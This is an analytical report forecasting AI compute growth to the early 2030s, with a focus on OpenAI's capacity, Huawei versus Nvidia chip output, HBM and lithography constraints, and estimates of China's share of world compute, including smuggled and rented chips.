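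That share may be too high. The energy analysis company Enverus estimates that AI used 20–25% of EUV capacity in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030. A 30% share throughout would give a world total of only 260–290 GW by 2031. However, according to Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, ASML now plans to raise its EUV machine production capacity by about 30% in 2027. That is a faster increase than Longport's figures assume. EUV supply makes very fast growth unlikely in the early 2030s but does not determine the rate.

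Better chip designs will help less if they use more silicon. Nvidia's Feynman chips, due in 2028, will reportedly stack two layers of logic, giving them more than 500 million transistors for each square millimetre they cover, compared with 224 million for Rubin. But each Feynman layer has only about 250 million, so most of the improvement comes from using twice as much silicon. In Dean's model, the extra silicon counts as production, not efficiency, and it uses up wafers.

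### The leader's growth factor to 2031

Europe 2031 forecasts that annual growth in AI compute will fall from 3.4-fold historically and about 2.2-fold today to 1.25-fold by 2031. The last figure is for growth in power capacity, from 300 to about 370 gigawatts. Compute grows faster than power capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its compute quadrupled, so each gigawatt provided about a third more compute every year. If that gain continues at 1.3-fold a year, 1.25-fold growth in power capacity means about 1.6-fold growth in compute.

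Outside forecasts put OpenAI's compute capacity at 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, about 2.6 to 3.2 times the 1.9 GW it had a year earlier. OpenAI itself forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027 (Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example) and aims for 30 GW by 2030, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI To Scale-Up AI Compute Capacity To A Whopping 30GW By 2030*.

| Period | Growth of leading company's compute per year | Basis |
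|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5x | OpenAI's disclosed capacity |
| 2026 | About 4x | 5–6 GW at the end of the year |
| 2027 | About 2.8x | 12 GW at the end of the year |
| 2028–2030 | About 1.8x | 30 GW at the end of 2030 |
| 2031 | About 1.6x | Same growth as the world total |

The later rows are the least certain, since OpenAI has raised its targets before and another company could overtake it. Still, a constant growth rate of 3.4-fold a year fits this path poorly. OpenAI's compute grew faster than that in 2025 and probably in 2026, enough to add about three months to its lead over a rival growing fivefold a year. But from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030, its compute would grow about 65-fold, rather than the 450-fold implied by the constant rate. The compute ratio in 2030 would then be a seventh of what the constant rate implies, and the arrival gap would be more than a year shorter.

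The AI Futures Project has lowered its long-range forecast of AI compute. Its 2025 work implied 435 GW worldwide by 2030. Its update gives 300 GW, with the American share falling only from 87% to 84%, according to an earlier draft of Europe 2031's forecast. American compute would therefore grow at almost the same rate as the world's. The group prepared the update for its next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in July. That scenario is a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

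A slowdown in 2028 matters little if transformative AI arrives before it. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure later revised to 75%, and expected slower growth in training compute to hold progress back. By November the group had changed its view, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. If so, the growth factors of three to four in the upper rows are the relevant ones.

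### Electric power

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and some forecasters expect the difference to grow. The scenario *A 2032 takeoff story* puts the United States at 600 GW and China at about five times as much. A reader replied that this should not matter, but probably used much too low a figure for chip output in 2030. The reader said that even 50 million H100e a year would need only about 50 GW. Nvidia alone is on course to make nearly half that many in 2026.

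Dean also expected power to be a minor constraint. He projected that AI would use about 50 GW in the United States by the end of 2027, around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. He assumed 750 watts per H100e in 2025, including power for the rest of the data centre, but OpenAI's figures imply nearly 1,100.

Electricity could limit American compute before chip supply does. Dean expected American generating capacity for all purposes to grow from 1,280 GW to 1,350 GW between April 2025 and the end of 2027, or about 25 GW a year. Europe 2031 assumes that the United States will have a little under 70% of world AI capacity. At that share, if world compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and its power needs double annually, new American data centres would need more than 25 GW in 2027. On Europe 2031's slower path, they would pass that level in about 2028. Bain's *How can we meet AI's insatiable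 demand for compute power* (2025) puts American demand at only 100 GW in 2030, which would require about 16 GW a year, less than the growth in generating capacity that Dean expected.

These dates are rough. Data centres can use existing power stations outside peak hours, and a company spending $50 billion on a gigawatt of computing can afford to build its own generators. But solar farms produce much less on average than their rated capacity, so 25 GW of new capacity may support far less than 25 GW of data centres. Local shortages can arrive much sooner than national ones. Air Street Press reports that power, land, cooling and permits now constrain new clusters.

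American companies can respond to a power shortage at home by building data centres abroad. The United Arab Emirates has announced 5 GW of data centres and Saudi Arabia 3.5 GW. Chips there would still count as American as long as the US government controlled access to them, so a shortage might move American compute abroad more than reduce it.

China has plenty of power but far fewer chips than the US. Its chips use more than twice as much power per H100e as American ones, but even at 2.5 kilowatts each, the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need only about 2 GW. If China held 15% of the world's AI capacity in 2030, as Europe 2031 roughly assumes, it would need about 45 GW, a small part of its electricity supply.

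## Forecasts of chip output in China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's production of AI compute, so forecasts of Chinese output are mostly forecasts of Huawei's. Epoch AI's model of 2026 output starts with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's scarcest input. It estimates how much HBM Huawei can get, how many chips that memory can supply and how much compute those chips would provide.

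### From memory to chips

Before the United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei and that the stockpile will run out in 2026. Smugglers bring in more HBM. Two Chinese companies, CXMT and the much smaller XMC, have only just begun to make it in quantity.

Huawei also designed a version of its new Ascend 950 chip, the 950PR, that probably doesn't use HBM. It uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in large volumes. The 950PR suits the first stage of answering a prompt, which needs more arithmetic and less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. The 950DT has the same processor but uses HBM.

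| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column counts each 950 as about 0.5 H100e and each 910C as about 0.8. The total is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e. The chip count matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expectations. Huawei's total is less than 4% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia, and it reaches 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. Chinese HBM supports about a seventh of Huawei's compute this year. The smuggling figures are very speculative, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

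Huawei's chip count nearly doubles from 800,000 in 2025, but its compute grows more slowly because the 950 is weaker than the 910C. The 950's two logic dies are about 400 square millimetres each, down from 665 in the 910C. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, but the 950 depends mainly on SMIC, and smaller dies are less likely to contain defects. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that 653,000 of the 2025 chips were 910Cs. Those alone provided about 520,000 H100e of compute, so Huawei's compute production grows at most 1.7-fold in 2026.

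Growth up to 2025 is even harder to estimate. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that Huawei made 200,000 chips in 2024, but Patel and colleagues put its shipments at 507,000. The number of chips therefore grew either fourfold or 1.6-fold in 2025, depending on which figure for 2024 is right.

Epoch AI bases its forecast of Chinese HBM production on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many silicon wafers CXMT will devote to it per month at the end of each year: 5,000 in 2025, 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that XMC will add a tenth as much, and that Huawei will get all of XMC's output and 75% of CXMT's, falling to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, and production reaches the estimated monthly rates only at the end of each year. Accounting for both reduces the 2026 estimate by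 a factor of four.

If Huawei had only this memory, it would make roughly 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. The estimate is uncertain, but Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times Huawei's even at the extremes. A shortage of logic dies or packaging could reduce Huawei's output further.

### The starting point decides the direction

Counting only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, Nvidia out-produces Huawei by nearly 200 to one in 2026 and would out-produce it by 100 to one in 2028, so Huawei is catching up. Including Huawei chips with foreign memory lowers the 2026 ratio to about 25 to one. The 2028 ratio excludes those chips, so comparing it with the 25 to one figure makes Huawei seem to be falling behind.

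| Huawei chips included in 2026 | 2026 output | 2028 output | Growth per year | Nvidia's output divided by Huawei's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 880,000 H100e | About 1 million | 1.07x | 26, rising to 100 |
| Only those with Chinese HBM | 120,000 H100e | About 1 million | 2.9x | Nearly 200, falling to 100 |

Nvidia's output grows 2.1-fold a year in both rows, from 23 million H100e to nearly 100 million. The upper row is closer to what Chinese AI developers will experience, because this year's chips do contain foreign memory that Huawei will have to replace. The lower row is a better guide to growth after 2028, because the stockpiled memory can be used only once.

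Neither row treats the 950PR well. The lower row leaves the chip out, although its memory is probably Chinese. Counting it would raise Huawei's output of chips with domestic memory to about 500,000 H100e in 2026. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's plans of later chips without HBM, but AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reported in September that a 960PR will follow in the third quarter of 2027. If Huawei made 750,000 of these in 2028, at about 1 H100e each and with the same kind of memory as the 950PR, its output of chips with domestic memory would reach 1.75 million H100e. That is 1.9-fold growth a year from 2026, slightly slower than Nvidia's.

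Epoch AI also splits the gap into memory and compute per gigabyte of memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte. In 2028 it has 11 times as much memory and nine times as much compute per gigabyte. So Huawei makes up most of its disadvantage in memory but loses about half of that gain because Nvidia's chips improve faster. Smuggling cannot easily make up the rest. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still produce about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

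With growth factors of 2.9 and 2.1, the formula puts parity 14 years after 2028, or about 2042. That date is sensitive to the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. If Huawei made only half as many chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 as Epoch AI estimates, but still reached 1 million H100e in 2028, its growth factor would rise from 2.9 to 4.1 and the formula would put parity seven years after 2028. The lower 2026 output would make Huawei seem much closer to catching Nvidia, even though its forecast output for 2028 would be the same.

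The growth is also uneven. CXMT's HBM capacity rises sixfold during 2026, then only 1.8-fold in each of the next two years. Much of the 2.9-fold rate comes from starting near zero.

### Faster growth after 2028

In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Some analysts expect total capacity of only 1.4 million wafers a month. In Epoch AI's case, China would be making HBM from 18 times as many wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei would produce 12–18 million H100e in 2030. Even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, it would be about seven times Huawei's.

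Going from 1 million to 12–18 million H100e in two years means growing 3.5- to 4.2-fold a year. If both companies kept up their pace, with Nvidia growing 2.1-fold a year, parity would come between about 2035 and 2037 instead of in 2042. If Nvidia's growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year after 2028, as SemiAnalysis's spending forecasts imply, parity could come by about 2033. These dates assume that China's fast growth lasts well past 2030, which Epoch AI does not forecast.

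Faster growth would move the date of parity by five years or more, but it would shorten the time Huawei needs to reach a fixed level of output by only about one year. At 2.9-fold growth, Huawei would match Nvidia's 2028 output about 4.3 years after Nvidia does. At the faster rates, it would take 3.2 to 3.7 years.

Much of the growth in the optimistic forecast comes from an assumption about chip design. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will make only the Ascend 980 in 2030, that performance will keep doubling with each generation and that the chip will have 384 GB of memory. The 980 would then have about three times as much computing power per gigabyte as the 960, the chip in the 2028 forecast. Without that improvement, the same memory would be enough for only 4–6 million H100e, and Huawei's output would grow 2- to 2.4-fold a year and might not gain on Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls the chip's specifications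 highly uncertain, and a chip with more compute per gigabyte needs more silicon from SMIC.

### A forecast from chip counts

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 forecast for the Council on Foreign Relations, is based on the number of chips rather than the amount of memory. It came out just after the Trump administration announced sales of the H200 to China, which McGuire opposes. Its best-known result is that Huawei produces 5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures rest on assumptions meant to favour Huawei and are double McGuire's median case, which already uses the high end of public estimates.

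| Year | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's chips as a share of Nvidia's | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 18% | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 30% | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 40% | 2% |

McGuire assumes that Nvidia's chip production grows 50% a year and that each new Nvidia design makes up 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second. For Huawei, McGuire assumes that the chips are all 910Cs in 2025, evenly split between 910Cs and 950s in 2026, and all 950s in 2027. On these assumptions, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025 but only a little over three times as much compute, a growth factor of about 1.8 a year. The shares imply that Nvidia's compute grows nearly threefold a year. In the median case, Huawei's share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

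Epoch AI's later estimates for 2026 provide a partial check on McGuire's forecast. They put Huawei's output at 1.5 million chips, halfway between McGuire's two cases, and Nvidia's at 5.9 million, fewer than McGuire assumed. Both companies also produce less compute than in McGuire's high case, but the two overestimates offset each other, so Huawei's share is still close to 4%.

McGuire thought the 950's lower performance might mean SMIC was struggling to make good AI chips. Epoch AI's less pessimistic explanation is that smaller dies give more working chips per wafer. But both explanations depend on SMIC having difficulty making large dies.

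### The case for faster growth

The best argument for much higher Chinese output is that China already has the factories to make the logic dies. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they considered these figures conservative. Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of dies. It has also been building its own plants and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. The research firm TrendForce relayed a report that three new plants meant to supply Huawei could together exceed SMIC's existing output on comparable lines, and that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026.

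Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were not a limit, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. Ending the memory shortage could therefore produce a year of growth even faster than the fivefold rate in the opening example. But 5 million 910Cs equal about 4 million H100e, or 17% of Nvidia's output in 2026. The jump would also happen only once. By Patel and colleagues' estimate, SMIC's advanced capacity grows by a third each year, so Huawei would then need better yields, better chips or its own plants to keep increasing its output several-fold a year.

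The memory shortage could also ease sooner than Epoch AI expects. *Escape Velocity*, by the analyst firm Futurum, puts China only one product generation behind in HBM. In 2024, SK Hynix shipped large quantities of HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. CXMT is producing its equivalent in 2026 and plans the next generation for 2027. CXMT also bought years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected sanctions that never came. Patel and colleagues thought older machines would be good enough for much of the work, and estimated that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers.

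SMIC's spare capacity is less certain than it looked in 2025. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider it a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability. Competition for this capacity matters most to Huawei's smaller rivals, such as Cambricon, which wanted to more than triple its AI chip output in 2026. TrendForce warned in *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) that the company might not get enough wafers.

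Counting the other Chinese designers does little to change the ratio of American to Chinese output. If Huawei makes 80% of Chinese AI compute, China's output in 2026 is about 1.1 million H100e. World production is about 35 million if Nvidia has kept its share, so the ratio of output from American designs to output from Chinese designs is a little over 30, compared with 26 for Nvidia and Huawei alone. Google's chips add more to the American side than Cambricon's add to the Chinese. The other Chinese designers make China's growth slightly faster. In Epoch AI's model, they get a rising share of CXMT's memory. If they used it as efficiently as Huawei, China's output from domestic HBM would grow 3.1-fold a year between 2026 and 2028 instead of 2.9-fold, reaching nearly 1.5 million H100e.

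#### Bernstein's surplus

The brokerage Bernstein forecasts that China will make more AI chips than it needs by 2028. It expects Chinese companies to overcome their shortages of HBM and manufacturing capacity, according to Zuhair in *China's AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand*. The forum user gotodistance reposted the underlying figures in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. In these figures, the value of Chinese supply rises from $16 billion in 2025 to $19 billion in 2026, $39 billion in 2027 and $91 billion in 2028, when demand is $88 billion.

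This forecast has nearly the same growth rate as Epoch AI's, but a higher level of output. Supply in dollars grows 2.2-fold a year between 2026 and 2028. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, as it has worldwide, compute grows 2.8-fold a year. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and compute per dollar improves at the same rate, $91 billion would buy nearly 4 million H100e. That is more than twice what Epoch AI's memory forecast allows for all Chinese designers, but only about 4% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

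Even with such a surplus, Chinese companies could have fewer chips than their American rivals, because the surplus is measured against what they plan to buy. The $88 billion of demand in 2028 is less than Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2026. McGuire adds that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on data centres as Chinese ones, mainly because the Chinese companies could not get chips. Demand forecasts based on the Chinese companies' budgets may therefore be too low, since demand could rise with supply.

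It is also uncertain when China's supply of AI chips will exceed demand. Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告*, a report on China's AI chips, forecasts that demand will become the main constraint as early as 2027. It identifies logic manufacturing and packaging, not memory, as the main bottlenecks of 2025. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* instead finds that the gap between China's demand and supply is still widening and that access to HBM, advanced manufacturing and packaging remains severely constrained.

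#### Lithography and stacked chips

China is also trying to build the EUV machines that SMIC lacks. According to a December 2025 Reuters report cited by *Intelligence Portal*, a website on Chinese chips, China has completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen and expects its first working chips between 2028 and 2030. Epoch AI expects Chinese advanced lithography only after 2030. The difference matters little for total output before 2030, because China would need many more machines than one prototype. At Longport's figure of 3.5 machines per gigawatt, ten Chinese machines as productive as ASML's would supply about 3 GW of data centres a year. ASML makes about 70 machines a year.

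Another way Huawei fits more transistors into a chip is by stacking two or more layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. Its 2026 phone processor uses the method for part of the chip and has 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint. Bernstein thinks Huawei could eventually match the density of TSMC's 1.4-nanometre process without EUV, which would help SMIC by sustaining demand for its most advanced lines.

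Stacking logic dies is much harder for a large AI chip than for a phone chip. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone dies work, the same density of defects leaves only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. About half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would then work, but only about 1% of stacks of the large dies, ignoring any failures in bonding the layers. Manufacturers can improve on this by testing dies before stacking them, though not every bonding method allows that. Huawei plans its first AI chip with stacked logic for 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

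### Measures that favour China

Chip counts can mislead. In McGuire's table, the number of chips Huawei makes rises from 18% of Nvidia's to 40% in two years, while its share of the compute falls by more than half. Huawei's use of smaller dies also inflates its count, since two weak chips count twice as much as one chip with their combined performance.

Market shares have a different flaw because they depend on what foreign companies are allowed to sell. *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (TMTPost, 2025) reports Bernstein's forecast that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market would fall from 66% in 2024 to 54% in 2025 and 8% in 2026, while Huawei's would reach about 50%. Suppose a Chinese company has a quarter of a market in which Nvidia has 54%. If Nvidia leaves and nobody replaces its chips, the Chinese company's share rises to 54% even if it makes no more chips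 than before, and the country gets less than half as much new compute.

Memory bandwidth is a more serious alternative, since it often limits how fast a chip can generate answers. By this measure, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. If those trends continued, Huawei would match Nvidia in bandwidth around 2037, about five years earlier than in H100e. Forecasts that assume most compute goes to running models should give this measure some weight.

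Forecasts of China's share of world compute often measure it in electric power. Europe 2031 puts China at about 11% of world AI capacity today in gigawatts but about 5% in H100e, because Chinese hardware needs more power for the same work. The AI Futures Project expects the share in gigawatts to approach 16% by the end of the decade, and Europe 2031 uses about 15% for 2031. If the difference in efficiency stays the same, 15% of the power would be about 7% of the compute. The share of compute would be lower if China replaced its Nvidia chips with less efficient domestic ones.

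Even that share requires fast growth in Chinese production. The 45 GW that China would need for a 15% share in 2030 would power about 18 million H100e of Huawei's current chips. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei would produce about 17–24 million H100e using Chinese HBM between 2026 and 2030, most of it in the final year. Without that growth, China could reach 15% only through large imports, much higher output of chips without HBM, or hardware that uses even more power.

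### What would prove the forecasts wrong

| Forecast | Result that would contradict it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: about 1 million H100e from Chinese HBM in 2028 | CXMT far exceeds 55,000 HBM wafers a month in 2027, or its yields quickly approach SK Hynix's | CXMT's HBM3E yield is 20–30% |
| Epoch AI: 12–18 million H100e in 2030, if all goes well | The Ascend 970 and 980 do little more computing per gigabyte than the 960 | None yet |
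| McGuire: 1–2% of Nvidia's compute in 2027 | Huawei makes well over 4 million chips, or much faster ones | Huawei has brought the 960DT forward |
| Patel and colleagues: under 1 million Huawei chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM | Huawei makes more with Chinese memory alone | About 990,000, mostly without HBM |
| Bernstein: supply exceeds demand by 2028 | Shortages and price rises continue through 2028 | Prices rose 20–50% in September |

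The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, relays a Reuters report of 28 October that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. According to that report, only 20–30% of CXMT's chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. If the 950DT depends on this memory and not on an earlier CXMT product, Huawei can finish few of the 240,000 chips that Epoch AI expects to be made with Chinese HBM in 2026. However, raising the yield from 25% to 70% would nearly triple CXMT's output from the same number of wafers.

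Huawei's plan to release a faster chip early could reduce the total compute it produces, because the new chip uses more memory. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Ascend 960DT will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of the original plan. The 960 should be twice as fast as the 950. But *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (ServerNews, 2026) gives the 960DT 288 GB of memory, three times as much as the version of the 950DT in Epoch AI's model. While memory is the limit, switching from that chip to the 960DT would cut the number of chips by two-thirds and total compute by a third. Huawei could avoid this loss if CXMT's memory output rose in time or if it fitted less memory to each chip.

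SMIC's results show strong demand but are weak evidence about AI processors. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, but *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) attributes the unexpected part of the AI-related demand to supporting components such as controllers and specialty memory. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) similarly reports that in the first half of the year, Chinese foundries were full and profitable making older kinds of chips but had not closed the gap in lithography. A teardown in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) found that SMIC's newest process is denser than before but still much less efficient than its foreign competitors'.

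SMIC also has little spare capacity. It used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter, while it was raising prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). In the third quarter it used 97.3%, and its total capacity grew by only about 20,000 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, according to *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (凤凰网, 2026). To double its advanced capacity from 45,000 12-inch wafers a month within a year, SMIC would need to add about 25,000 8-inch equivalents of monthly capacity each quarter. It may have converted older lines or added more in other quarters, but at the third quarter's pace it would miss that target even if all its new capacity went to advanced chips. The slower expansion that Patel and colleagues forecast would need only about 8,000 a quarter.

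*China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports a longer-term forecast that China will meet 66% of its own demand for advanced chips by 2035. The forecast includes chips for phones and other products as well as AI, so it does not directly contradict Bernstein. But if it is right, Chinese AI chip designers will still be competing with other industries for advanced wafers well into the 2030s.

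## Counts of the chips each country holds

Chinese designers supply only about 3% of the AI compute made in 2026, but Chinese companies have also bought Nvidia chips legally, smuggled in others and rented more abroad. Counts of existing chips put China's share of the world's compute between 5% and 15%. The ratio of US to Chinese compute depends heavily on that share. If the US has 75% of the world's compute, it has 15 times as much as China at a 5% share and five times as much at a 15% share.

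### Owners, customs records and supercomputers

The lowest figure for China's share comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which counts chips by owner. It divides the chips each vendor has sold among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, or a little over a million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle each owned more than all Chinese companies combined, and Google alone had about five million H100e. Yam News's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026) reports that Epoch AI put the total American share at about 75%.

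The Chinese total in this count covers Huawei's chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips sold to customers in mainland China. It leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the output of Huawei's smaller Chinese rivals. It includes some chips that are not yet running, because vendors record a sale when they deliver the hardware, sometimes to a company that still has to build it into servers.

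Manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so Epoch AI can track them through customs records, then add China's own production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China has a larger share of the chips by number, 18% according to Yam News, so its average chip has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

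This method may also catch some of the smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explains that China records imports by the country where the goods were made, while Taiwan records exports by the country it ships them to. If a server travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, Taiwan reports an export to Malaysia and China reports an import of Taiwanese goods, so only the Chinese record shows where the server ended up.

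The highest Chinese share comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiled a dataset of individual AI supercomputers from company announcements, existing lists and web searches. In March 2025, the US hosted 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China 15%.

| Count | Date | US share | Chinese share | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owners | End of 2025 | About 75% | Just over 5% | 13–14 |
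| Customs records | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | About 10% | 7 |
| Supercomputers, by location | March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 |

The 15% is the least reliable of these shares. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its coverage of Google's TPUs is poor because Google rarely publishes details of them. TPUs made up about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Leaving out all TPUs would make a true Chinese share of 10% appear to be 12.5%. The dataset is also older than the other two counts, and China's share has fallen since.

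Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's figures for Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because the figures include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. China therefore probably has more compute than the dataset lists, but its share isn't necessarily above 15%, because the dataset also omits most American compute. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues consider the dataset's split between countries broadly representative.

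China's share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031 points out that the same ownership data give China about 5% in H100e but 11.5% in gigawatts, because Chinese hardware is less efficient. H100e itself can be defined in different ways. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, or at 16-bit arithmetic if they don't support 8-bit numbers. A chip without 8-bit support therefore counts for half as much as it would under the TPP definition, which multiplies speed by the number of bits. This difference affects older chips most.

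### Legal imports and smuggling

Smuggling is the largest gap in the ownership data. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e legally, including its own production. Using the median estimate, smuggled chips would be about a third of China's total of nearly 1.9 million H100e. That total is about 9% of the world's compute, close to the 10% in the customs data.

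Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute rose from 159,000 H100e for 2024 to 480,000 for 2025, almost as much as Huawei's 910C chips provided that year. Smugglers moved only about 280,000 chips in 2025, but roughly half were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose chips are several times as powerful as Huawei's best.

Price helps explain the demand for smuggled chips. From 2024 until the American ban in April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's weakened H20 chips. These provided only about 220,000 H100e, at about $82,000 per H100e. In the largest smuggling case, the servers cost about $18,000 per H100e at the manufacturer's price. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times that price, but they would still provide more than twice as much arithmetic per dollar as H20s. The H20 is better at running models than its H100e figure suggests, though, because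 it has high memory bandwidth.

Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggling in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations reported as having left legitimate supply chains, which came to about 280,000 H100e. Nearly 90% of this comes from two cases. Prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e.

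The other estimate multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each probably sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Its median is 700,000. The two estimates agree, which is encouraging, but both depend on guesses about activity that nobody has observed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about 25% of diverted compute, but considers anything from 10% to 80% possible. Research on tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced the 25% figure.

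Other estimates are lower, mostly because they assume older chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025, about a third below Epoch AI's estimate, but its chip count was only a fifth lower.

Trade statistics suggest that smuggling continued in 2026. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. The trade category includes ordinary servers, but Malaysian and Indonesian shipments averaged $350,000–450,000 per unit, which suggests AI servers. At the prices above, $11 billion would buy roughly 300,000–600,000 H100e.

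SemiAnalysis puts the total at more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips. This is about 1.4 million H100e at the 1,100 watts per H100e that OpenAI's figures imply. It is consistent with Epoch AI's median of 660,000 for the end of 2025 if smuggling was somewhat faster in 2026 than in 2025. Outsiders cannot check SemiAnalysis's total because much of its data is private.

### Rented compute abroad

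Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres is even harder to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to about nine million H100e. The upper figure is a theoretical limit, close to what remains after the leading American AI developers' use is subtracted. It would be more than half of the roughly 16 million H100e that American cloud providers own. But even the lower figure would raise the compute available to Chinese companies from 1.9 million to 2.5 million H100e, or from 9% to 13% of the world total.

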